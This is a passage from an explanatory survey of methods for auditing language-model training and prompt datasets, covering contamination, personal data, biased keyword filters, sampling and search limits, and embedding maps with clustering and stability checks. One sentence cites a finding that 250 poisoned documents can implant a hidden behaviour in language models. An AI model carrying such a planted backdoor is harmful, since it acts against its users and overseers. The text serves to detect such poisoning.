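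The percentages depend on what counts as a match. Elazar and colleagues counted a test example as a match if a single document contained all its parts, such as both sentences of a pair, with or without the answer. For 67 of 82 test sets, each of the four corpora they checked contained less than 5 per cent of the examples, but RedPajama contained every example in another, COPA. Dodge and colleagues checked the parts of each example separately. In QNLI, where a model must decide whether a sentence answers a question, C4 contained 53.6 per cent of the sentences but only 1.8 per cent of the questions. The sentences come from Wikipedia, which is also in C4, so most of these matches do not mean that the test has leaked.

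The matches in DCLM-baseline are more worrying, because a language model used to review them classified 82.6 per cent as containing both the question and its correct answer. But a dirty question shows only that a model trained on the corpus could have memorised the answer. Researchers have to test the model to learn how much its score has risen as a result. The search also misses reworded questions, so a clean result is not conclusive either.

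### Personal data, toxic text and keyword filters

Elazar and colleagues searched for personal data using character patterns typical of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, then checked up to 100 matches of each kind by hand in each corpus. They estimate that mC4-en, the English part of a multilingual web corpus, contains 201 million email addresses and four billion phone numbers.

The pattern for telephone numbers matched 505 million strings in The Stack, but a check of a sample by hand found that only 9 per cent were telephone numbers. Many other things in computer code have ten digits. The corrected estimate is 45 million. The pattern was designed for numbers grouped in the North American way, and checking its matches cannot show which telephone numbers it missed.

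Counts of toxic text vary even more with the method. The word list flagged only 0.01 per cent of C4, because Google had already removed pages containing words from a similar list, while the classifier flagged 5.8 per cent. peS2o, a collection of academic papers, ranked as the most toxic corpus under the word list, which surprised Elazar and colleagues. This may be partly because a single listed word was enough to flag a document, and the typical paper in peS2o is about twenty times as long as the typical page in C4.

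Such errors matter when developers use a word list to choose a model's training data. Google discarded every page that contained any word from a list compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the discarded pages by their vocabulary and found that only 31 per cent were in largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics. The filter removed 42 per cent of the documents that a classifier had labelled as African American English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those labelled as White-aligned English.

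In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 12 corpora. They looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. The classifier found it in as few as 0.007 per cent of the documents in a general corpus. They also tested 16 newer filters, which developers use to select documents by language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language.

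Deas and colleagues then asked three native speakers to read a sample of the C4 documents that the classifier had labelled as African American Language. The readers confirmed less than half of them. They agreed with 44.7 per cent of the labels assigned with 50 to 60 per cent confidence, but only 23 per cent of those assigned with more than 90 per cent confidence. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names of rappers. The readers thought 51 per cent of the documents that did contain features of the language were probably not by native speakers. Some were advertisements that companies had posted on social media.

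Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier, so their figure of 42 per cent is less exact than it looks. The direction of the effect is better supported, because Deas and colleagues used a separate program that recognises grammatical constructions and found that all the typical features of African American Language became rarer after Google's filtering.

Word counts can also suggest where a model's bias comes from. Dodge and colleagues tested a model pretrained on C4 and found that it favoured "Jewish" over "Arab" when it had to guess which of two people had done something good or bad. In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent for "Arab". This difference is consistent with the model's bias, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that it caused the bias.

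### What a random sample misses

Reading a random sample is a good way to catch mistakes like these and works well for anything common. If 5 per cent of documents have some property, a sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, however large the corpus is. But a sample can miss rare properties entirely. If a fraction f of the documents has a property, a random sample of n documents contains none of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

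Imagine that 250 documents in a corpus of one billion have something wrong with them, so that f is 0.00000025. An analyst who samples a million documents can expect to find 0.25 of them, and has a 78 per cent chance of finding none:

(1 − 0.00000025)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78

The sample would need about 12 million documents to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad document. A reader would also have to recognise it. At ten seconds per document, one person would need 69 working weeks of 40 hours to read even the smaller sample.

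A set this small can still affect a model's behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents could implant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

Sampling is still hard to avoid. Deas and colleagues had to sample their four largest corpora. In one of these, FineWeb, they analysed 38 million of 48.6 billion documents, which was enough to estimate the share of African American Language to within about 0.005 percentage points. But by the formula above, a sample of that size has an 82 per cent chance of missing every document in a group of 250.

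### What a search misses

A search covers every document, so it can find a single page among billions, but only if the analyst knows what to search for. Piktus and colleagues already knew the false rumour that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, so they could search ROOTS for it, and they found at least five passages making the claim. Their searches would have missed a false story that none of them had heard of.

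The wording of a query also affects what a search finds. Piktus and colleagues searched for "Two Muslims walked into", a phrase that earlier researchers had used to show that a language model associated Muslims with violence. The results included academic papers about that experiment. Only the shorter query "Two Muslims" brought up the many web passages that mentioned violence or terrorism. Exact search is also case-sensitive in both the ROOTS tool and infini-gram mini.

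A match may also mean something other than what the analyst assumes, so counts alone can mislead. ROOTS has 231 references to the death of Queen Elizabeth, but they concern Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, not Elizabeth II, who died in 2022. The abbreviation "LLM" stands for "large language model" in the academic part of the corpus, but in the web pages it usually refers to a law degree or a type of company.

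Finding a passage in the corpus also does not prove that the model learned it. BLOOM, the model trained on ROOTS, could complete Hamlet's "To be or not to be", which occurs in at least 47 places in the corpus. It could not complete a less famous line from *Macbeth*, although Piktus and colleagues found that line in at least seven places.

Analysts can widen a search with synonyms and other spellings, but they still have to think of the subject first. With a map of clusters, they don't need a query.

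## Drawing a map of a prompt dataset

Most prompt datasets, the collections of requests and answers used for supervised fine-tuning, hold between a few thousand and a few million records. That is small enough for an analyst to compute an embedding for every prompt, plot each prompt as a dot and browse the dataset by subject.

De Dampierre and colleagues used their software, Bunka, to map prompt-collective, a dataset of 9,333 community-written prompts. Their work is a convenient example because the dataset is small and they described every step. Bunka embeds the prompts, projects the embeddings to two dimensions, clusters them, names the clusters and draws the map. Each step involves choices, and other researchers have often made different ones.

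### Choosing what to embed

De Dampierre and colleagues embedded each prompt unchanged, using mxbai-embed-large-v1. In May 2024, this model had the highest score on a standard embedding benchmark among those with fewer than 350 million parameters.

An embedding of a raw prompt also reflects the prompt's language and wording. In *WildVis*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mapped WildChat together with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. Some clusters on their first map grouped conversations by language instead of subject, so they added a separate map for each language. They embedded only the user's first message, because embedding whole conversations gave less intuitive clusters. Later messages therefore don't affect where a conversation appears on the map.

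Another option is to have a language model summarise each prompt, then embed the summary. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, used GPT-5 mini to write a short English description of each prompt's topic, so that prompts would not be grouped together merely because they shared words. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a similar system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. They point out that asking the summarising model about the user's prompting style instead of the topic groups the conversations differently. They checked 200 summaries by hand and found 96 per cent accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

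### Projecting to two dimensions

The embeddings in Bunka's example have 1,024 numbers each, and no flat map can preserve all the distances between them. Projection methods differ in which distances they distort. Principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest of the common methods, keeps the two directions in which the embeddings vary most and discards the rest. With text, this often makes unrelated subjects overlap on the map.

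The t-SNE algorithm converts distances into probabilities. For each pair of prompts i and j, pᵢⱼ is high if their embeddings are close, and qᵢⱼ is high if their dots are close. It moves the dots to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). Because each term is weighted by pᵢⱼ, the divergence rises sharply when similar prompts are placed far apart, but much less when dissimilar prompts are placed close together.

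De Dampierre and colleagues used UMAP, which Leland McInnes and two colleagues introduced in *UMAP* (2018). It links each prompt to its nearest neighbours and gives each link a strength:

v = exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

Here d is the distance between the two embeddings, ρ is the distance from the prompt to its nearest neighbour, and σ adjusts the scale to how crowded that part of the dataset is. UMAP merges the strengths in the two directions into a single vᵢⱼ. On the map, the corresponding strength is wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + aD²ᵇ), where D is the distance between the dots. The algorithm then minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets of strengths:

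C = Σ [vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − wᵢⱼ))]

The first part of the sum pulls linked prompts together, and the second pushes unlinked prompts apart. *Dimensionality Reduction using Elastic Measures* (2022) gives the default values as a ≈ 1.929 and b ≈ 0.7915. With these, moving two fully linked prompts from a distance of 1 to a distance of 2 raises their term in the sum from 1.07 to 1.91. Moving two unlinked prompts from 10 to 20 lowers theirs only from 0.013 to 0.005. UMAP therefore strongly constrains which prompts are neighbours but only very weakly constrains how far apart two unrelated subjects lie. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) similarly says that both t-SNE and UMAP keep local distances and exaggerate global ones.

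UMAP has two main settings. Raising the number of neighbours gives more weight to the broad layout and less to local detail. Lowering the minimum distance between dots packs them more tightly, which makes groups easier to see but can also make them look more distinct than they are.

UMAP is usually faster than t-SNE, and one version of it learns a function that can place new prompts on an existing map. Deng and colleagues chose it for that reason. But t-SNE may be better for rare material. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) looked at species with too few photographs to form their own cluster. After t-SNE, 60 to 74 per cent of them ended up as outliers that an expert could review, whereas after UMAP 52 to 78 per cent were grouped with similar-looking species. If the same is true of prompts, a few strange requests would be easier to overlook on a UMAP map.

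### Clustering before or after the projection

K-means looks for the k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre, Σ ‖x − μ‖². De Dampierre and colleagues set k to 15 by hand, because more clusters would have made the map hard to read. Jung and colleagues, who wanted to compare chatbots within each cluster, tried values from 100 to 600 and settled on 400. More clusters gave more specific subjects but left fewer prompts in each, which made the comparisons less certain.

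HDBSCAN, the main alternative to k-means, finds dense regions separated by sparser ones. The analyst sets the minimum cluster size, and the algorithm determines the number of clusters. It leaves points outside the dense regions as outliers, which seems better suited to a miscellaneous dataset than assigning every prompt to a cluster, as k-means does. Tamkin and colleagues tried other methods but stayed with k-means because kinds of conversation blend into one another and seldom form separate groups.

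The analyst also decides whether to cluster the full embeddings or the projected ones. Tamkin and colleagues cluster the full embeddings and use the projection only for display, so errors in the projection can't affect the clusters. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) sets out the usual objection to this approach: in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally far away. The BERTopic software therefore reduces the number of dimensions before clustering. Bunka also projects the prompts before clustering them.

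Running k-means on the dots' positions on the map produces clusters whose outlines never overlap, because k-means divides the plane with straight lines halfway between neighbouring centres. This would happen even if the prompts formed one continuous cloud, so neat borders on the map are no evidence that the subjects are distinct. K-means will also merge two unrelated subjects if the projection happens to put them in the same place.

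Tests on data with known categories suggest that reducing the number of dimensions before clustering helps, though perhaps not all the way to the two that readers can easily see on a map. In *German Text Embedding Clustering Benchmark* (2024), using UMAP first improved the scores of k-means and one other method by about 13 to 15 per cent. Reducing with PCA gave by far the worst results, and HDBSCAN came last on five of six datasets, possibly because it treated too many texts as noise. HDBSCAN did well on the animal photographs, where its agreement with the true species rose from 0.90 in two dimensions to 0.94 in 32 (1 would be perfect) and then levelled off.

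### Naming the clusters

To find a cluster's most typical words, BERTopic joins all its texts into one long document and scores each word with class-based TF-IDF (c-TF-IDF):

W = f × log(1 + A / F)

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, F is its count across all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. A word scores highly if it is frequent in the cluster and rare overall. A chi-squared score instead compares the observed count O with the count E expected if the word were spread evenly. In its simplest form it is (O − E)² / E, applied only to words that occur more often than expected.

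Suppose a dataset has three clusters with 1,000 nouns each, so that A is 1,000. The last two columns score four nouns as possible names for the cooking cluster:

| Noun | Cooking | Physics | Programming | c-TF-IDF | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recipe | 30 | 0 | 0 | 106 | 40 |
| temperature | 24 | 21 | 0 | 75 | 5.4 |
| saffron | 5 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 6.7 |
| example | 60 | 60 | 60 | 113 | 0 |

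For "recipe", c-TF-IDF is 30 × log(1 + 1,000/30) ≈ 106. The expected count is 10, so chi-squared is (30 − 10)² / 10 = 40. The word "example" is equally common everywhere, so its chi-squared score is zero, but it has the highest c-TF-IDF score of the four words because it is so frequent. An analyst who uses c-TF-IDF may have to remove such words first.

To label each cluster, Bunka extracts nouns and two-word phrases, keeps only the most frequent tenth of the nouns, and lists the ten most specific to the cluster. De Dampierre and colleagues say that it measures specificity with chi-squared and cite Grootendorst for the method, but his paper uses c-TF-IDF. Users can replace the list with their own name for the cluster or ask a language model for one.

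Language models write more readable names, but the names depend on which examples the model is given. In *Arena Explorer*, Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2025) map the topics of prompts from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They give GPT-4o 20 prompts from each cluster, chosen from those that fit it best and have fewer than 100 words, so long or untypical prompts don't influence the name. Tamkin and colleagues give Claude 50 random summaries from each cluster and 50 from just outside it, and ask for a name that distinguishes the two groups. When they checked 5,904 conversations against their clusters' names, about 3 per cent did not clearly belong.

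### Outlines, density and typical prompts

Bunka places each name at the centre of its cluster and draws the cluster's convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the dots. A single stray prompt can greatly enlarge this outline, so a cluster with a large outline doesn't always contain many prompts.

The shading comes from kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every dot and adds the bumps up, so the colour is darkest where there are most prompts. Wide bumps merge neighbouring groups, and narrow ones turn every few prompts into a separate patch. The shading also reflects UMAP's adjustment for crowding, which stretches dense parts of the dataset and shrinks sparse ones. The prompts in a dark patch may therefore be no more alike than those in a pale one.

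Finally, Bunka ranks the prompts in each cluster by how many of the cluster's specific nouns they contain. A prompt with five of the top 20 nouns will probably be near the top of the list. The ranking favours long prompts, which have room for more nouns. Reading the top of the list is a quick way to find out what a label such as "temperature, heat, water" refers to, and the bottom is a good place to look for prompts that don't belong.

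### What Bunka's map showed

The map of prompt-collective included areas for web development, mathematics, business and marketing, creative expression, physical sciences, cooking, psychology and political science. It gives a useful overview of a dataset that no one person is likely to have read in full.

Web development lay near business and marketing and away from mathematics on the map, and De Dampierre and colleagues took this to reflect the difference between application and theory. They thought cooking was close to physical sciences because both use a vocabulary of materials, and that psychology was close to political science because both study human behaviour.

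These interpretations are all plausible, but de Dampierre and colleagues offered them after seeing the map and did not test them. The cooking interpretation would be the easiest to check, by counting the terms the two clusters share. The mathematics interpretation is weaker because it depends on a long distance on the map, and UMAP does little to preserve long distances. Another possible explanation is that prompts about websites and marketing lie together because users are asking the model to produce something in both, while in mathematics prompts they are asking for an answer. The map's overall shape also changed when the researchers switched embedding models.

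They justify reading distances this way partly by Tobler's first law of geography, which holds that near things are more related than distant ones. But that law is about fixed geographic locations, and an algorithm chose the positions of these prompts.

### Tools for larger collections

BERTopic is a set of interchangeable parts that many analysts build on. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) used it to sort users' prompts by topic, reducing their embeddings from 1,536 dimensions to five with UMAP, clustering them with HDBSCAN and using GPT-4-Turbo to name the clusters. The largest of the 600 clusters held only 1 per cent of the prompts, and the paper concluded that the prompts were diverse.

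*WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) labels a map by squares instead of clusters. It divides the map into four squares, each of those into four more, and so on, then labels each square with its most typical words. As the user zooms in, it shows the labels for smaller squares. Labelling 1.8 million texts at three levels of detail took about 55 seconds on a laptop. Wang and colleagues mapped 1.8 million prompts for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, together with 1.8 million of the resulting images. The prompts formed two large regions, art and photography, and the photography region contained a small cluster about celebrities. Images were more concentrated than prompts in an area of artistic portraits and less concentrated in an area about films. The paper presents this analysis of real data as the work of an imaginary researcher, who guesses that the generator has trouble with photorealistic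 faces, but nobody tested the guess.

Apple's Embedding Atlas can draw even more points. In *Embedding Atlas*, Ren, Hohman and colleagues (2025) report that it redraws four million synthetic points 60 times a second on a laptop, and more than ten million points 25 times a second, not counting the time needed to embed real texts. The tool finds clusters from the density of dots on the map, which is linked to charts, so selecting a country or price range highlights the matching texts. In a demonstration with 196,630 wine reviews, most of the wines were American, and reviews of wines from the same region tended to lie together. Ren and colleagues have not yet tested whether the tool helps analysts.

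Nomic Atlas, a commercial tool, has the clearest record of being used to change a training set. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) describes how Nomic AI, which makes Atlas, collected about a million prompts with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and loaded them into the tool. The map had large blobs of nearly uniform records. The team used it to find and remove records in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had refused, given malformed output or answered very briefly. They also dropped one source, P3, because many of its prompts had produced one-word answers. That left 437,605 prompt-answer pairs. The team did not train a model on the uncurated set for comparison, so the effect of the curation on the model is unknown.

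### Hierarchies named by a language model

A reader can take in 15 labels at once, but not 600, so several teams have a language model group small clusters into larger ones. Tang and colleagues clustered about 52,000 English prompts, then ran the whole procedure again on the names and descriptions of the clusters. The three largest broad categories were technical programming, creative writing, and puzzles and mathematics. One of the narrow categories was parodies of the video game Genshin Impact.

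Tamkin and colleagues used Clio on a million conversations with Claude, as well as on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 is for writing the summaries. To test the system, they had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right one of 20 categories, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. But they gave Clio the categories in advance, so the test is stronger evidence that it can sort conversations into a sensible scheme than that it can create one.

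Their own examples from WildChat suggest that inventing one is harder. Questions about concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" and about reducing the load on a graphics chip both ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Jung and colleagues had a similar problem when GPT-5.2 arranged their 400 clusters, because some of its categories were much more general than others at the same level. They added a tenth of the higher categories by hand and moved 13 per cent of the clusters. The final version had 8 broad and 53 intermediate categories.

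| Tool or project | Collection | How it groups and names texts |
|---|---|---|
| Bunka | 9,333 prompts | K-means after UMAP; typical nouns |
| BERTopic on Chatbot Arena | 600 clusters of prompts | HDBSCAN after UMAP; GPT-4-Turbo |
| WizMap | 3.6 million prompts and images | Squares of the map; typical words |
| Nomic Atlas for GPT4All | About 1 million prompts with answers | Automatic topics |
| Embedding Atlas | 196,630 reviews; over 10 million synthetic points | Density on the map; automatic labels |
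| WildVis | Two collections of about 1 million conversations, 1,500 shown from each | No clusters; the user searches and reads |
| Clio | 1 million conversations | K-means before projection; Claude names and nests |
| Arena Explorer | About 52,000 prompts | HDBSCAN after UMAP; GPT-4o, in two rounds |
| Jung and colleagues | 135,634 votes on pairs of answers | K-means without projection; GPT-5.2 and manual repair |

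### What a map shows well

A map is a good way to see what a dataset covers, as long as the reader keeps in mind how finely it divides the topics. Jung and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the prompts in a 2025 dataset from LMArena concerned programming and software, and they called the dataset heavily skewed. A year earlier, LMArena's own team had stressed the diversity of its prompts, and its largest cluster held 1 per cent of them. The two datasets differ, but a gap like this would appear even for the same set of prompts, because programming prompts can be grouped together or split into many categories.

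Gaps are harder to see because the projection only arranges the prompts that exist. An empty patch on the map does not stand for a missing subject, and if a dataset has no questions about tax, no hole appears where they would have been. To find gaps, the analyst has to compare the map with something else, such as a list of expected subjects or a second dataset in another colour. Deng and colleagues plotted WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M on the same map and could see at once where one had many conversations and the other had few, and they found more creative writing in WildChat.

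Reworded versions of the same prompt lie close together on the map, which makes repetition easy to see. Jung and colleagues found, for example, that people asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a popular way to trip up chatbots, 205 times, with small changes of wording. More than 1,000 other prompts were only greetings, such as "hi there". People still picked a winner between the two replies in 79 per cent of those cases, although the replies were often about equally good.

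Perhaps the most useful things on a map are islands, small groups of dots far from everything else. The distance itself means little, but the isolation is a reason to read what is in the group. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Deng and colleagues found islands of conversations about chemistry, and in WildChat they found an island of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Tamkin and colleagues, who clustered summaries instead of first messages, also found a large share of Midjourney requests in WildChat, so that group is unlikely to be an artifact of one projection. A developer who fine-tunes on WildChat to get a general assistant is also training it to write prompts for an image generator.

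## Checking how far a map depends on the analyst's choices

Two teams using different methods both found the Midjourney requests in WildChat. Most clusters on a published map have no such confirmation, because they come from one procedure that was run once. A reader can't tell which of them would disappear if the analyst used another embedding model, asked for more clusters or changed the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). To find out, the analyst has to make the map again with these choices changed and measure how much it differs.

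### The adjusted Rand index

The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie proposed in 1985. It compares two clusterings of the same texts by checking, for every pair of texts, whether each clustering puts the two together or apart.

Suppose that with embedding model A, six prompts fall into the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and with model B into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Six prompts make 15 pairs:

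| | Together under B | Apart under B |
|---|---|---|
| Together under A | 4 pairs (1–2, 4–5, 4–6, 5–6) | 2 pairs (1–3, 2–3) |
| Apart under A | 3 pairs (3–4, 3–5, 3–6) | 6 pairs |

The clusterings agree on 4 + 6 = 10 of the 15 pairs, which gives a plain Rand index of 0.67. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because two random clusterings would also agree on many pairs, mostly by keeping them apart. *Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015) notes that the Rand index approaches its maximum as the number of clusters grows. With 15 clusters of equal size, random clusterings agree on about 88 per cent of pairs.

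The ARI removes the agreement expected by chance:

ARI = (index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index)

The index is the number of pairs that are together under both models, which is 4. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) describes the usual assumption behind the expected value, which is that the clusters keep their sizes while the prompts move between them at random. Model A puts 6 of the 15 pairs together and model B puts 7, so by chance 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs would be together under both. The maximum is the average of 6 and 7, which is 6.5.

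ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32

An adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1 means the clusterings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Adjusting for chance can change the conclusion. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) gives an example in which the Rand index is 0.677 but the ARI is −0.014.

### What an ARI of 0.42 means for Bunka

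De Dampierre and colleagues used the ARI to test their map by repeating the procedure with four other embedding models, asking for 15 clusters each time. The clusterings from the two models that ranked best on the embedding benchmark had an ARI of 0.42, and the team concluded that the clusters "remain fairly similar".

That seems generous, because which prompts end up in a cluster together depends heavily on the embedding model. If all 15 clusters were the same size, an ARI of 0.42 would mean that when one model put two prompts together, the other separated them 54 per cent of the time. By chance it would separate them 93 per cent of the time, so the models do agree to some extent.

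An ARI is also hard to judge in isolation. *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance* (2019) says that a value of 0.78 is hard to interpret. An ARI of 0.82 for one pair of clusterings doesn't necessarily indicate closer agreement than 0.73 for another pair, because the chance level may differ.

Bunka's test does not include a comparison with repeated runs of the same embedding model. UMAP and k-means both make random choices, so a second run can produce different clusters, and De Dampierre and colleagues do not report how different. If two runs with one model had an ARI of 0.45, switching models would hardly matter, whereas an ARI of 0.9 would mean that the embedding model accounts for most of the disagreement.

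The team acknowledges that every setting affects the result. Bunka lets users try different numbers of topics until the quality seems good enough, so they risk stopping when the map matches what they already believed.

Such choices can also affect a trained model. When de Dampierre and colleagues selected a sixth of a preference dataset for training, they divided the chosen answers into 30 topics and the rejected answers into another 30. They call this number arbitrary. They treated two topics as the same if they shared at least two of their ten typical terms, and kept the prompts from the 13 topics that had no match. They do not report whether 20 or 50 topics would have led to a similar selection.

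### What a flat map distorts

Most of the evidence on projections comes from biology, where researchers use t-SNE and UMAP to map cells by the activity of thousands of genes. A cell's record is a long list of numbers, like an embedding.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that these maps do more harm than good. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbours on the map. On average, fewer than 14 were the same. They also ranked cell types by how close they were to one another, and the rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the original data. Groups of cells that were all close together in the original data looked the same on the map as groups that were all far apart.

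A map has only two dimensions, so some distortion is unavoidable. Chari and Pachter calculate that keeping all the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20 per cent would take at least 1,842 dimensions. This must be a worst case, since Bunka's embeddings of a similar number of prompts have only 1,024 dimensions to begin with.

To show how arbitrary the maps are, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On their two measures, the elephant preserved the original distances about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

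Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that both measures concern only distances. They instead guessed each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the map. The guesses were right more than 90 per cent of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62 per cent of the time with the elephant or with PCA. The cell types came from clustering, which might have favoured some methods, so Lause and colleagues also simulated data with known types. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

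The two results are compatible. Lause and colleagues also found that every method kept fewer than 40 per cent of a cell's exact neighbours. If prompts behave like cells, most dots around a cooking prompt will be cooking prompts, but often not the ones most similar to it. Maps of prompts may well be less accurate than maps of cells, because topics blend into one another more than cell types do. The teams agree that the maps distort distances and that analysts should check their findings in the original data. They disagree about whether a map is a good source of ideas. Lause and colleagues, who think it is, have the better case, because an analyst can test an idea before relying on it.

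*Ptolemy* (2026), which maps the steps of data analyses, advises readers to trust that nearby dots are similar and that dots in a cluster belong together, but to ignore a dot's position on the page. This is sensible, although the results on neighbours suggest that groups of dots are more reliable than individual pairs.

Even a wide gap between clusters may exaggerate the difference between them. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, explain why. For each text i, t-SNE converts the distance d to every other text j into a probability:

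p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities and the map stay the same. Suppose there are two groups of prompts, with a squared distance of 1 within each group and 4 between them, so prompts in different groups are twice as far apart. Adding 96 to every squared distance puts prompts in the same group 9.85 apart and prompts in different groups 10 apart. The groups are now barely separate, but t-SNE draws the same map. UMAP does not have this exact property, but its map also looked much the same when Bergam and colleagues weakened the clusters in a real dataset this way.

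Both t-SNE and UMAP adjust for crowding, so cluster size and density are unreliable on their maps. *DRtool* (2025) adds that both methods often show clusters where the data have none.

Maps can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. When they added 1,100 distant points to a set of 2,225 BBC news articles, t-SNE placed those points inside the existing clusters. These results complicate the finding from animal photographs that t-SNE is better than UMAP at keeping rare species visible. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP is reliable for finding a few strange prompts.

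New texts placed on an existing map, such as a batch of prompts, could also seem to match the old dataset simply because that dataset determined the layout. Chari and Pachter saw a similar effect when they used UMAP to place evenly spread artificial points on a map of real cells. The points took on a structure like that of the cells.

### Whether the labels describe the clusters

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009), the best-known test of topic labels, used human judgments to evaluate topic models. These models represent each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of probable words. Researchers had usually judged them by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents.

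The study tested three models, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. In one task, participants had to pick out a word from another topic that had been mixed in with a topic's five most probable words. Most people can spot "apple" among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. But in a topic that included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven of the eight participants picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's five most probable words. In another task, participants read the start of an article and picked the one topic out of four that did not belong to it.

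The correlated topic model usually predicted best, but people found its topics the hardest to recognise. The results also suggested that topics become less useful to people as they become more specific, so using more clusters does not guarantee a more informative map.

Testing labels on people is slow, so researchers came to rely on automatic coherence scores. A common one, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures whether a topic's typical words tend to occur together:

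NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

If "oven" and "flour" each occur in 1 per cent of texts and occur together in 0.5 per cent, their NPMI is about 0.74. An NPMI of 0 means no association, and 1 means that the words always occur together. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) found that coherence scores ranked one model best in cases where people saw no clear difference.

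A more demanding test is whether people can use a label. For *ProxAnn* (2025), Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues showed participants 15 keywords and seven documents from a topic and asked them to name the topic. The participants then rated how well seven further documents fitted that name, so the researchers could check whether the documents the model ranked as most typical also fitted best. NPMI did not help predict how topics would do, as its correlations with the human results ranged from −0.18 to 0.01.

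LDA, a topic model from 2003, did better on this test than BERTopic, and for several BERTopic topics the documents that the software ranked as more typical fitted worse. BERTopic ran with its default settings, so careful tuning might have helped. The participants were able to do the task well. With six clusters based on Wikipedia's own categories, their agreement was at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 and 0.44 for BERTopic's topics from Wikipedia.

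Language models now write many of the labels, and they do it well. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people rated labels for concepts inside a model without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The language model's label beat the human one with a probability of 0.62. Its advantage was smallest where the words behind the label were least coherent, which suggests that the language model was not just better at making things up.

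For *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), one person named 15 categories of reasoning without seeing the names a language model had given them. Eight names matched, six partly matched and one did not. The person's names tended to describe the subject, as in "Calculate physical properties", while the model's tended to describe the method, as in "Applying Known Formulas". Both kinds of label can be accurate, but they would give readers different ideas of what a model learns from a dataset.

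A label that fits a cluster's typical members may still be wrong for many of the others. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) clustered sentences from book reviews, then had GPT-4.1 find an intruder that had been added to four sentences from one cluster. It succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time when the four sentences came from the centre of the cluster, 77.4 per cent when they were chosen at random, and 72.4 per cent when they were chosen at random and the intruder came from the nearest cluster. Guessing would give 20 per cent, so the clusters were real, but they were much less clear at their edges than at their centres.

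### A routine for checking a map

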